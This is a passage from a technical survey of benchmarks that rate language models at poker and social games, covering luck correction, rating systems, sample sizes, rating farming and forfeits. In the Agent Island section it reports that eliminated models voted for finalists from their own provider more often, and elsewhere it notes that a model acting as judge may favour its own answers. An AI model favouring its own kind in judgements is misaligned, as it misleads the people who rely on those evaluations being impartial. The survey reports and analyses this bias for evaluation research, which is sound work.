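with the average weighted by the events' true probabilities. Over many hands, this difference averages zero whatever the estimates are. If a program absurdly valued the jack, queen and king at 5, 1 and 0, the corrections would be −3, +1 and +2, which still add up to zero. Poor estimates remove less noise, but they don't favour anyone, and a player can't improve its expected score by playing to suit the method.

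In a million simulated hands of no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds to 4. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so evaluations with AIVAT need about 90% fewer hands.

When two language models play each other, the exact probabilities of their choosing each action are unknown, so the scoring can correct only for luck with the cards. In the same experiments, an older method that does this reduced the standard deviation by only 18%, so about a third fewer hands are needed for the same precision.

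### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker training company GTO Wizard, published a benchmark in March 2026. GTO stands for "game-theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium strategy. Models play two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates a Nash equilibrium. It had previously beaten Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, by an average of 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands in a 150,000-hand match.

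Each model played 5,000 hands, starting each with 200 big blinds. The prompt included the cards, the betting so far, the legal actions and a statement that the opponent was trying to approximate an equilibrium. The models couldn't use a calculator or a solver. The researchers also entered simple programs, including one that always folded when it could. They spent about $5,200 on the models, including $1,915 on GPT-5.4.

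| Player | Luck-adjusted result (bb/100) | 95% margin | Actual result (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | ±6.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | ±7.3 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | ±8.6 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | ±4.5 | −30.4 |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | −57.5 | ±13.5 | −54.9 |
| Always folds | −64.6 | ±3.4 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | ±25.6 | −173.1 |
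| Random moves | −284.9 | ±29.6 | −301.7 |
| Always bets everything | −380.6 | ±4.3 | −332.4 |

The paper reports the best score as −16 ± 3, but the 3 is one standard error, so the 95% margin is about ±6. The first three models are too close to rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly worse than GPT-5.3.

Without AIVAT, GPT-5.4 would have seemed to beat GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman program, by 29 bb/100. Averaging over the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held reduced GPT-5.4's winnings to 5.5 bb/100. Subtracting 9.6 for good cards and 13.8 for favourable choices by the opponent left GPT-5.4 with a loss of 17.8 bb/100.

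The program that always folds is a useful baseline because it loses only the forced bets. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much, so it would have done better by folding every hand. Grok 4, at −60.0, did about as well as always folding. The best models lost about a quarter as much as Grok 4, which shows considerable knowledge of poker, but all of them still lost heavily by professional standards.

Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit. It called with a queen of diamonds and a nine of spades partly because of the "strong playability" of a hand it took to be suited. GPT-4 once announced five of a kind when there were three fives among the shared cards. Provost and colleagues think that such errors explain some but not all of the gap. A simple check would be to state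 in the prompt whether the two cards share a suit and see how much the score improves.

GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* was supposed to keep these results up to date. In June 2026 its page still carried the claim that no major language model had won, but its results table was marked "coming soon". These scores therefore cover models from early 2026 and earlier, and later ones may do much better.

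### Mistakes that a fixed opponent misses

Poker players can make two kinds of mistake. A value mistake is a move that loses money even against a perfect opponent, such as calling a bet with the jack in Kuhn poker. A frequency mistake is a reasonable move made too often or too rarely.

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker never bluffs with the jack but otherwise plays correctly. This doesn't change its average result against a first player that follows the equilibrium table, because the second player loses one chip on average with the jack whether it bets or checks. But a first player that adapts to the flaw could always fold the queen to a bet and always bet the king, which would raise its average result by 1/9 of a chip per hand, from −1/18 to +1/18.

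GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to particular opponents, so Provost and colleagues say their benchmark only detects value mistakes. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a player that always plays Rock, like the one in Riemer and colleagues' experiment, would get a perfect score against a fixed equilibrium opponent.

This blind spot probably makes language models look stronger than they are. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An expert who noticed this would know to fold ordinary hands when GPT-5.3 raised again. The models also varied their play much less than GTO Wizard AI did. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably very exploitable, meaning they would lose much more to an opponent that targeted their weaknesses.

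The benchmark also doesn't reward reading opponents. GTO Wizard AI has few weaknesses to find, and the prompt covers only the current hand, so a model can't carry what it learns about its opponent into later hands.

Small games avoid the first problem because researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) notes that this is possible for Kuhn poker and for Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. Softmax's OS Poker competition reports exploitability in both games alongside results in full hold'em. Kuhn poker has only 12 situations in which a player must choose, so a researcher could ask a model for its move 400 times in each and estimate the probability of each move to within about five percentage points. That takes 4,800 calls, fewer than a single 5,000-hand match requires. The test wouldn't show how the model plays hold'em, and the model may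 have seen Kuhn's solution in training.

Testing whether a model can read opponents requires opponents with known flaws. A designer could have a model play many hands as the first player against the program that never bluffs, show it all the previous hands, and measure how much of the available 1/9 of a chip it gained. Repeating the test with a program that bluffs too much would catch a model that just folds a lot. This test comes closer to measuring functional theory of mind than a match against a solver, although a program that keeps a table of past play could also pass.

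### What expert rules add

In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) used GTO Wizard's benchmark to test whether models play badly because they don't know enough poker or because they can't apply what they know. Their main example is Claude Opus 4.6, which described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair when it held three fours.

They wrote a program that analyzes each hand before the model sees it. The program identifies how strong the hand is, what kind of shared cards are on the table and what the betting so far suggests. It then picks the relevant advice from a library written by expert players and rules out actions that the experts consider unreasonable. The model chooses among the remaining actions. The researchers also tested the program without a language model by always taking the first action on its list. Every player in the table below played at least 5,000 hands, and the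 ± figures are one standard error.

| Player | Ordinary prompt (bb/100) | With PokerSkill (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| No language model | | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and for GPT-5.5 the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 also clearly improved when combined with the rules, but neither Claude model was reliably better than the rules alone. The result for Opus 4.7 is so uncertain that its improvement could be luck.

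Li and colleagues conclude that the models already have the knowledge and need help applying it. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the library also supplies knowledge, including tables of which hands to play and how often. It does show how much a harness can change a poker score, since Claude Opus 4.6 went from −20 to −8.

The paper also says all three assisted models outperform Slumbot, because they lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did. That comparison is indirect. Slumbot played its match in 2022, GTO Wizard AI may have changed since, and a model that lost less to it than Slumbot did would not necessarily beat Slumbot.

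### Other ways to test poker

PokerBench avoids luck by asking about single decisions. Provost and colleagues describe it as 11,000 situations that a solver has analysed, so a researcher can compare a model's choice with the solver's. This takes few resources and can show which kinds of decisions a model gets wrong. But correct play often means choosing between actions at random, with set probabilities. If the solver bluffs a third of the time, neither "bet" nor "check" is the one right answer, and a researcher has to repeat the question to see whether the model bets about as often as the solver. Provost and colleagues also object that because people picked the situations by hand, the benchmark doesn't cover everything that comes up in play.

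Kaggle's poker benchmark has models play against each other, so in principle it rewards exploiting opponents' weaknesses. Kelly says that players must infer their opponents' hands and adapt to their styles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set out to test how well models adapt over time by reading long records. They consulted professional players about the prompt, which tells the models to maximise their expected winnings. Without that instruction, a model might reasonably play cautiously to protect its chips, and its score would reflect its choice of goal as well as its skill.

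Kaggle can't see language models' exact probabilities, so it reduces the effect of luck by mirroring hands. The players play each deal twice, swapping cards the second time, so that both get the good cards once. This removes much of the luck of the deal, but not the luck of whether a bluff meets a strong hand. Kaggle also used a very large sample of 180,000 hands per model. Its test is the best of these for comparing models with one another, but a model could rank high by exploiting weak models and still lose to an expert.

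Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) puts ten models at one table for games of 100 hands. Models keep their chips from hand to hand and are eliminated if they lose them all. The ratings depend on the final order of chip counts and eliminations, so surviving can matter more than winning the most chips on average. The test also covers a situation that two-player matches miss, because with more than two players an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average.

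Vals AI reused the same shuffled decks with different seatings. In one comparison, different models played the same pair of aces from the same seat, and their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467. The results were still very noisy, and a model that finished first in one seating went out early in another. GPT-5.2 came first of 17 models, while GPT-5.1 ranked seven places below the older GPT-5. That gap might be real, but new models play as few as 50 games, so confirming it would take a larger sample.

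The smaller tournaments provide even less evidence of which model plays better. In October 2025, the website PokerBattle had nine models play no-limit hold'em for five days. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes o3's victory to its consistent play. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* reports that o3 won $36,691 in play money over 3,799 hands, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641. With a big blind of $20, they won 48 and 44 big blinds per 100 hands, respectively. That difference is far too small to show that o3 was the better player.

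*LLM Poker Arena* had six models play 1,000-hand matches against each other, and GPT-5 won by 143 big blinds per 100 hands. A margin that large probably means GPT-5 was better on average than the other five, though the lower rankings are less certain.

The weakest case is *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), in which each model played just 100 hands against Slumbot, so the results reflect luck more than the models' skill. The small model Qwen3-4B won 154 bb/100 while GPT-5 lost 73, even though nearly a third of Qwen's replies were unreadable and the harness replaced them with a check or a call.

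The table below gives a rough margin of error for the average result in each test, again assuming a standard deviation of 10 big blinds and no correction for luck. Reckless play would widen these margins, while mirrored hands and reused decks narrow them.

| Test | Hands per model | 95% margin (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| *Implicit Strategic Optimization* | 100 | ±196 |
| PokerBattle | 3,799 | ±32 |
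| *LLM Poker Arena* | 5,000 | ±28 |
| Vals AI, new models | At least 5,000 | ±28 |
| Kaggle | 180,000 | ±5 |

A cheaper way to get large samples is to have models write poker programs, which can then play any number of hands. Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues did this for six-player games in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, and Claude 4 Sonnet came first. Their test measures programming as well as strategy, and it reveals little about how a model would respond to an opponent during a game. But it suits the parts of poker that a solver can handle, since a model that understands equilibrium play can write it into a program instead of working it out again in every hand.

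## Turning match results into ratings

A model that wins 80% of its matches against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins half its matches against strong ones, so win rates rank players fairly only if they all face the same opponents. Rating systems try to correct for differences in opponents by giving each player a number. Two players' numbers can then be used to calculate how likely one is to beat the other.

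### Elo and Bradley–Terry

The Elo system comes from chess. If player A's rating is *d* points higher than player B's, A's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For example, Patel's 430-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6 in Blood on the Clocktower gives 10^(−430/400) ≈ 0.084. The higher-rated model's chance of winning is therefore 1/1.084, or about 92%.

Only the gap between two ratings on the same leaderboard is meaningful, so a rating of 1100 on one leaderboard can't be compared with 1100 on another. If A beats B in three quarters of their games, A's odds of winning are 3 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of 191 points. Adding gaps multiplies the odds, so if B also beats C three quarters of the time, the formula puts A 382 points above C and gives A 9 to 1 odds of beating C, even if the two have never played each other.

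In the original Elo system, ratings change after every match. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula for the probability of winning, but researchers usually fit it to all the results at once, by finding the ratings that make those results most likely. SocialGym uses this method so that the order of the matches makes no difference. Most of its games had only six matches per pair of models, too few for ratings updated after each match to settle.

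SocialGym's fit also pulls every rating slightly towards the average of 1000. Without such a pull, a player that won all its matches would get an infinite rating. The pull has the most effect when there are few matches, as there are for single games, so the single-game ratings are probably closer together than the models' real abilities.

### TrueSkill

TextArena and the MindGames competition use TrueSkill, which researchers at Microsoft published in 2006. For each player, it stores μ, its best estimate of the player's skill, and σ, the standard deviation of that estimate. TrueSkill assumes that a player's performance in a match is the player's skill plus luck, which has a standard deviation of β. New players start with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, and β is normally 25/6.

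In a game without draws, suppose W beats L. The update begins with two quantities:

*c*² = 2β² + σ_W² + σ_L²

*t* = (μ_W − μ_L) / *c*.

The update uses *v* = φ(*t*)/Φ(*t*) and *w* = *v*(*v* + *t*), where φ(*t*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *t* and Φ(*t*) is the area to its left. A more surprising result gives a larger *v*. The update raises the winner's μ by *v*σ_W²/*c*, lowers the loser's by *v*σ_L²/*c*, and multiplies each player's σ² by 1 − *w*σ²/*c*², which reduces it.

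For two new players, σ² is 69.4 and β² is 17.4, so *c*² = 173.6 and *c* = 13.2. Their μ values are equal, so *t* = 0, *v* = 0.798 and *w* = 0.637. Each μ moves by 0.798 × 69.4 / 13.2 = 4.2, so the winner's rises to about 29.2 and the loser's falls to about 20.8. Each σ² shrinks to 69.4 × (1 − 0.637 × 0.4) = 51.8, which gives both players a σ of about 7.2.

A player's rating changes more when it is less certain. If a newcomer beats a veteran with a μ of 25 and a σ of 1, the newcomer gains 5.4 points but the veteran loses less than 0.1.

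Readers who ignore σ can be badly misled. *MINDGAMES* reports that the top agent in one Codenames table from MindGames' final stage had a rating of 31.4 ± 6.7 after a single game. The agent in seventh place had a rating of 30.4 ± 1.4 after 75 games, and was the highest-ranked agent to have played the 30 games needed to qualify. One standard remedy is to rank players by μ − 3σ, a level that their skill almost certainly exceeds. This gives the top agent a score of 11.3 and the seventh-place agent 26.2.

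### Teams and several players

Guertler and colleagues chose TrueSkill partly because it handles teams and different numbers of players. They also found that it reached a reliable estimate faster than Elo. TrueSkill treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, and after a match it changes the ratings with the largest uncertainty (σ) the most. It can't separate the contributions of teammates unless they also play with other partners. In a match between more than two sides, it compares each side with the one that finished just below it.

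SocialGym instead breaks each match into pairs. In a free-for-all, every pair of players counts as a match that the higher scorer won. In a team game, each player is compared with each member of the other team, so a match between a team of two and a team of four produces eight identical results. SocialGym estimates the uncertainty in its ratings by resampling these pairwise results. This treats the eight results as separate evidence, so the published intervals are probably too narrow.

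The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to a whole finishing order. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares it to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. Each player has a positive skill λ, and its chance of finishing first is its share of the total skill. Each later place is drawn the same way from the players who are left. If A, B and C have skills of 3, 2 and 1, the chance that they finish in that order is 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3.

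*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) applies this rating model to a game based on the television show Survivor. Seven language models play. In each of five rounds, they talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Across 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 had the highest estimated skill, 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10. Against six opponents with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 48% of its games (5.64/11.64), compared with 14% if all seven players were equally skilled.

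Murphy's version uses only the winner of each game, so a runner-up gets no more credit than the first player voted out. Using the order in which players finished could have made the ratings more precise. GPT-5.2-pro ranked seventh after five games, but the 95% interval for its skill is 0.37 to 4.67, which includes the ratings of almost every model from the bottom third of the table up to second place.

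Plackett–Luce also assumes that a player's skill doesn't depend on who else is in the game. Murphy found evidence against this. Eliminated players were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist made by their own provider, even though the players had anonymous names. OpenAI models favored OpenAI finalists by 15.7 points, while any such preference among Anthropic models was too small to establish. Eleven of the 49 models were OpenAI's, including the top four, so this preference may have contributed to their lead. Murphy released the votes, so anyone could recount the finals without same-provider votes to see how much the order changes.

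### What one number hides

All of these systems rate players on a single scale, which can't represent how some sets of players perform against each other. For example, if three agents play Rock, Paper, Scissors, one always choosing Rock, one Paper and one Scissors, and each pair meets ten times, every agent wins ten matches and loses ten. All three get the same rating, so the formula gives each player a 50% chance of winning any match between them, even though every result is certain.

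Suppose someone enters a second copy of the Scissors agent. It draws with the first copy, and each draw counts as half a win for both. The table shows the Bradley–Terry ratings before and after, with the average set at 1000.

| Agent | Wins, three agents | Rating | Wins, four agents | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 10 of 20 | 1000 | 20 of 30 | 1092 |
| Paper | 10 of 20 | 1000 | 10 of 30 | 908 |
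| Scissors (each copy) | 10 of 20 | 1000 | 15 of 30 | 1000 |

Rock has gained 92 points without changing its play, and the formula now gives it a 74% chance of beating Paper, which always beats it. A rating therefore depends on the opponent pool, the set of players the agent faced. Extra copies of a player shift ratings systematically only when some pairings don't follow the formula. Otherwise, they just make the ratings more precise.

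He and colleagues checked for this in SocialGym by dividing each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker ones. The model's win rate was within two percentage points of the prediction in 21 of 25 cases. When they recalculated each rating using only top, middle or bottom opponents, it moved by 8 points on average. This is good evidence that the overall ratings don't depend much on whether a model faced strong or weak opponents, but not that there are no cycles, because the three agents above would pass the same test perfectly. Their ratings are equal, so they count as similar opponents, and each wins exactly half its matches, as predicted. To find a cycle, a designer has to compare the predicted and actual results for every pair, separately for each game.

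Pools of opponents can differ a great deal. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their SocialGym matches against the other nine models but only 37% against GPT-5-mini itself. In MindGames' Secret Mafia tables, the leader among small open models won 73% of its games and had a rating of 27.2, while the leader of the unrestricted division won 83% and had a rating of 13.9. These numbers don't show which agent was better. The unrestricted division's pool included the organisers' baseline agents, so the higher win rate there may just mean easier games. The team In2AI entered the same trained model in both divisions of the other track, and the model's final scores were 34.2 and 38.0.

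Repeating a task has much the same effect as repeating an opponent. Suppose A wins 60% of its Werewolf matches against B but only 30% of its poker matches. If a suite contains one version of each game, A wins 45% overall and is rated 35 points below B. If the designer adds two more versions of Werewolf, A wins 52.5% and is rated 17 points above B. Hidden-role games make up 43% of SocialGym's rated matches, but this seems not to have distorted its ranking, since giving all five game families equal weight produces nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.96).

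### Equilibrium ratings

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, propose a rating that is unaffected by exact copies. It weights opponents and tasks by how often a strategic player would choose them, instead of averaging over whichever ones happen to be in the pool.

In the Rock, Paper, Scissors example, the equilibrium is to pick each kind of agent a third of the time. Adding a second copy of Scissors doesn't change any agent's score, because the two copies split the third that went to Scissors. Rock still wins a third of its matches against this mixture, loses a third and draws a third, so it scores zero, as do the others.

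Liu and colleagues applied this to language models' answers to users' prompts. In their three-player game, a "king" and a "rebel" each choose a language model, and a third player chooses a prompt. A judge compares the two models' answers. The king and the rebel each score when their own model's answer is better, and the prompt player scores when the two answers differ clearly in quality. The rebel gets the lowest possible score if it picks the same model as the king. A model's rating is how much the king's score would change if, at an equilibrium, the king switched to that model while the other players kept their strategies. No switch can raise the king's score at an equilibrium, so the highest possible rating is zero.

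A test of the method started with 17 models' answers to 500 prompts and added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. After 250 copies, Gemini had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500 copies.

A game like this can have many equilibria, so the researchers need a rule for choosing one. The usual rule, which favours the most even mixture, failed because extra copies change what counts as even. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a new measure that accounts for copies. Their guarantee covers only exact copies, although near-copies disturbed the ranking only gradually. The ranking also depends on the type of equilibrium. Gemini 1.5 Pro comes first alone when the players choose independently, but ties for first with two GPT-4 models when their choices can be correlated.

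Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge in these tests, and the researchers warn that it may have favoured its own answers. A game with rules that decide the winner avoids that problem, but the method still requires a result for every pair of models on every task. These tests required eight judgements for each of 136 pairs on each of 500 prompts, or 544,000 in all. The researchers say the method can handle tens of models on ordinary hardware but would be hard to scale much further.

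The choice of method also depends on what the designer wants to measure. A few prompts that separate the strongest models largely determine the ratings, which suits a contest for first place. But if people ask one kind of question far more often than another, the repetition reflects what they need, and a method that ignores it measures something else. For a suite of social games, a simpler first step would be to publish a table of results for every pair of models in every game, so that readers can see cycles and near-identical games for themselves.

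### How many games a ranking needs

Suppose one model beats another in seven games out of ten. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true win rates that fit this result reasonably well. If *p* is the observed win rate, *n* the number of games and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If a model wins seven games out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 40% to 89%, so the model that won more games may well be the weaker one. The interval narrows slowly with more games, as the table shows for a model that keeps winning 70% of them.

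| Games | 95% interval for the win rate | As a rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40–89% | −73 to +367 |
| 30 | 52–83% | +15 to +280 |
| 100 | 60–78% | +73 to +221 |
| 400 | 65–74% | +110 to +184 |

A win rate of 70% is a large advantage. If the better model would win only 55% of the time, a gap of 35 rating points, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 780 matches between the two. Poker needs far more, because the size of each win also varies. MindGames requires at least 30 matches per agent in three of its games. If an agent wins half of its 30 matches, its win rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Thirty matches are therefore enough to separate very good agents from very bad ones, but not to rank the top agents.

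Pooling opponents helps if the schedule is fair. SocialGym uses a balanced round-robin, in which every model meets every other, so that no model gets a better record by drawing easier opponents or playing the werewolves more often. In two-player games, each pair of models meets equally often. In team games, the two models in each pair also play each side equally often. In free-for-alls, every seat goes to a different model, all pairs play together about equally often, and the seat order is random.

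Even with this schedule, some of SocialGym's rankings are much more stable than others. Their split-half reliability ranges from 0.94 for hidden-role games to 0.55 for social strategy games, with economic games at 0.68. He and colleagues adjusted the correlation *r* between the halves upwards, to 2*r*/(1 + *r*), because each half contains fewer matches than the whole. The 0.55 for social strategy games therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.38 between the two halves. These games supply only 6% of the matches, so their ranking is weak evidence about any particular model.

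The overall ranking is much more reliable, at 0.97, and a random fifth of the matches was enough to reproduce most of it. But SocialGym's models range from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini, and models that differ so much are easier to rank reliably. The same schedule would give a less stable order for ten leading models of similar strength.

### Matchmaking and rating farming

Few online leaderboards have a balanced schedule, because entrants come and go. Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill can handle some imbalance because they account for opponents' strength, but they still need enough matches linking different groups of players. Retiring old models can weaken those links. Pairing players of similar strength makes win rates less informative, because it pulls them all towards 50%.

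Entrants can also exploit the schedule. In the first stage of MindGames, the organisers kept baseline agents of fixed ability online at all times so that nobody had to wait for a match. Some agents raised their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baselines, a practice called rating farming. Under Elo, for example, a player rated 400 points above its opponent is expected to win 91% of the time, so it gains a little from a win and loses a lot from a defeat. If it has found a trick that wins every time, its rating keeps rising by small amounts and never drops.

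For the final stage, the organisers reset all ratings, froze the baselines' ratings, raised the minimum number of games and mostly matched entrants with one another. They say these changes reduced the incentive to farm. But the pool was then rather small, and they recommend having more than 15 agents active at once in each track. Even a fair schedule can't correct for wins that come from opponents' invalid moves.

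### Entering many versions

A team that enters many versions of one agent has more chances to get a high rating by luck. In the unrestricted division of MindGames' Colonel Blotto, In2AI took seven of the top ten places, mostly with versions of its model that differed in training step or in how randomly they chose their words. Guertler and colleagues ask people to submit variants to TextArena under separate names, which keeps their results separate but doesn't stop anyone from advertising only the best one.

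The best evidence of how much this matters comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but one of their experiments is hard to dismiss. They entered two identical copies of a model under different names, and one scored 1052 while the other scored 1069, with four other models between them.

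Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 21 points, which means a standard deviation of about 11. The best of ten identical copies would on average score about 17 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22. Real versions also differ in quality, so a company that picks the best gains more than this. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. They also simulated the benefit of picking the best version, but their paper gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another, so the live experiments are the better guide.

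Every developer has to choose a version, and it is fair to choose the best one, but the rating is biased if it comes from the same matches used to make that choice. An organiser can remove this bias by requiring each team to name one version and then rating that version only on new matches. MindGames' reset between stages did part of this, but its unrestricted division still let teams enter several versions in the final.

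### The "Humanity" entry

TextArena has the opposite problem with people, because it gives them all a single rating under the name "Humanity". TrueSkill assumes that each entry has one skill level, which may drift but doesn't jump between matches. Suppose half the visitors are experts who beat a certain model 80% of the time and the other half are beginners who beat it 20% of the time. "Humanity" would win half its matches against the model and end up with the same rating, although no visitor is evenly matched with it.

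As more people play, σ shrinks and the rating looks more certain. But it is only more certain for the average visitor so far, and next month's visitors may be different. A model also gets the same credit for beating a beginner as for beating an expert, so two equally good models can get different ratings if one happens to face stronger players.

Separate ratings for frequent players, or a group of players whose experience the organisers had recorded, would be more useful. Without either, a model that ranks above "Humanity" at bluffing may not have outplayed any skilled bluffers.

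## Separating skill from invalid moves and forfeits

An agent can lose a game without being outplayed if it makes an invalid move, meaning a reply that the environment can't read or that the rules forbid. For example, it may forget the square brackets that the environment needs to find its move. In Codenames, it may give a clue that contains a word on the board, and in Mafia, it may try to protect a player who has already died. An agent forfeits when an invalid move ends the game or gets the agent removed from it.

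In the first TextArena paper, Guertler and colleagues warned that their early rankings depended on how well models understood the rules and format as well as on how well they played.

### How forfeits distort a ranking

Suppose agents A and B are equally skilled, but A forfeits 2% of their games and B forfeits 20%. They finish the other 78% and split them evenly, so A wins 39% + 20% = 59% of all games. Forfeits alone therefore create an Elo gap of 400 × log₁₀(59/41), or about 63 points.

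Forfeits can put the weaker player ahead. If players A and B finish 78% of their games and B forfeits 20%, B can win 60% of the finished games and A will still win 0.4 × 78% + 20% = 51.2% of all games.

Leaving out the forfeited games gives the right answer here only because the example assumes that forfeits happen at random. Real errors cluster at certain points in a game. In Kaggle's chess games, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that when a model needed many retries, only about 10% to 20% of them came in the first half of the game. One common error was leaving the king in check. A player that makes an illegal move in a lost position would probably have lost anyway, so leaving out that game removes a deserved loss from its record.

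Errors can also cluster in one kind of situation. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which tests models on positions from the board game Ludo, Qwen-Plus made illegal moves 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when the dice roll would have carried a piece past the finish.

### What to do with an invalid move

Every environment needs a policy for invalid moves, and each policy rewards something different.

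| Policy | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| End the game at once | Codenames in MindGames, after an illegal clue | Favours cautious play and lucky pairings with careless opponents |
| Allow retries, then end the game | Chess on Kaggle, after four failed attempts | Favours models that can correct themselves |
| Play a default move | Poker on Kaggle, which checks or folds after two failed attempts | Depends on how good the default is |
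| Skip the turn | Werewolf on Kaggle | Costs little when silence is safe |
| Discard the game | MindGames, after a timeout | Hides unreliable agents |

Allowing even one retry after an invalid move greatly reduces forfeits. Suppose 2% of an agent's replies are invalid and it makes 20 moves per game. If the first invalid move loses, the agent forfeits 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% of its games. With one retry per move, it forfeits only if two replies in a row are invalid, which happens in 0.8% of games.

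This calculation assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. But a model that has lost track of the board is likely to fail again, so retries help it much less than a model that made an isolated mistake. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, had 12 models play Chinese chess endgames against a strong chess program. In a version where models had to keep track of the board themselves, two weak models recovered from fewer than 5% of their rejected moves, while the four strongest recovered from at least 88%.

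The feedback a model gets before a retry also matters. Kaggle's chess harness reports only that the move was invalid, with no reason or list of legal moves, so the model has to find its own mistake.

A default move keeps the game going, but it can hurt the player who made the error, as the automatic "cooperate" does in the Prisoner's Dilemma when an opponent defects. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) shows that substituting a random legal move can instead help that player. Its two small language models gave invalid answers about 98% of the time when they replied in free text, and they won no games. When the researchers restricted them to legal moves, the errors disappeared, but the models still played worse than a program that chose among legal moves at random. Replacing the errors of models this weak with random legal moves would therefore improve their play.

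### Error rates in the MindGames competition

The best evidence on how forfeits affect social games comes from the MindGames competition at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. According to *MINDGAMES*, 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games. An open online stage ran from July to early October 2025. The final stage ran from October 24 to November 10 and included 4,264 of these games.

One track was Secret Mafia, and the other combined Colonel Blotto, Codenames and the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Each track had an unrestricted division and a division for open-weight models with fewer than 9 billion parameters.

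The table shows the percentage of games with at least one recorded error by any player.

| Game | Handling of invalid moves | Online stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Replaced with "cooperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then a loss | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue loses at once | 85.4% | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | Voting errors allow one retry, then a forfeit; Doctor and Detective errors are harmless | 77.9% | 50.3% |

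The zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma does not measure how well agents followed the format, because the environment corrected every error without recording it. The Codenames figure is also incomplete, because the recorded errors include only illegal clues. In a sample game in the paper, a team loses its turn because a player made no valid guess.

The number of players also affects these rates. Any of the six players in Secret Mafia can make an error, but only the two clue-givers in Codenames can give an illegal clue. If players err independently, a rate of 50.3% per game in Secret Mafia means that each player errs in about 11% of games, while 38.6% in Codenames means about 22% for each clue-giver. By this rough measure, agents had more trouble giving legal clues in Codenames than avoiding errors in Secret Mafia.

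### Whose mistakes decided the games

The top Secret Mafia agent in the small-model division made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129, leaving one error-free game. *MINDGAMES* calls this an error-survival confound, because an agent can rise in the rankings by staying in the game while others make errors, without deceiving anyone or detecting a lie.

Much of the trouble came from one agent, entered by the team Order of the Phoenix, which made errors in 111 of its 132 games. The division had only seven agents for six seats, so the other agents could not go long without playing alongside it.

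Small models only partly explain the errors. If almost every game in their division contained an error, the published totals imply that roughly 40% of the games in the unrestricted division did too, although that pool included the organisers' baselines and at least one small model. Some entries there were very reliable, and the winning team, Phoebus, reported no invalid moves with a system built on GPT-5-mini.

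The published counts of errors by "opponents" seem to include errors by teammates. In Codenames, the small-model entry from the team In2AI won about 39 of its 69 games, and the paper attributes illegal clues to its opponents in 34. If the agent had won all 34, it would have won only 5 of its 31 clean games, which is unlikely for the division's third-ranked agent. More likely, its own partner gave some of the illegal clues and lost those games for both of them. An audit would need to count teammates' errors separately, because they lower an agent's score while opponents' errors raise it.

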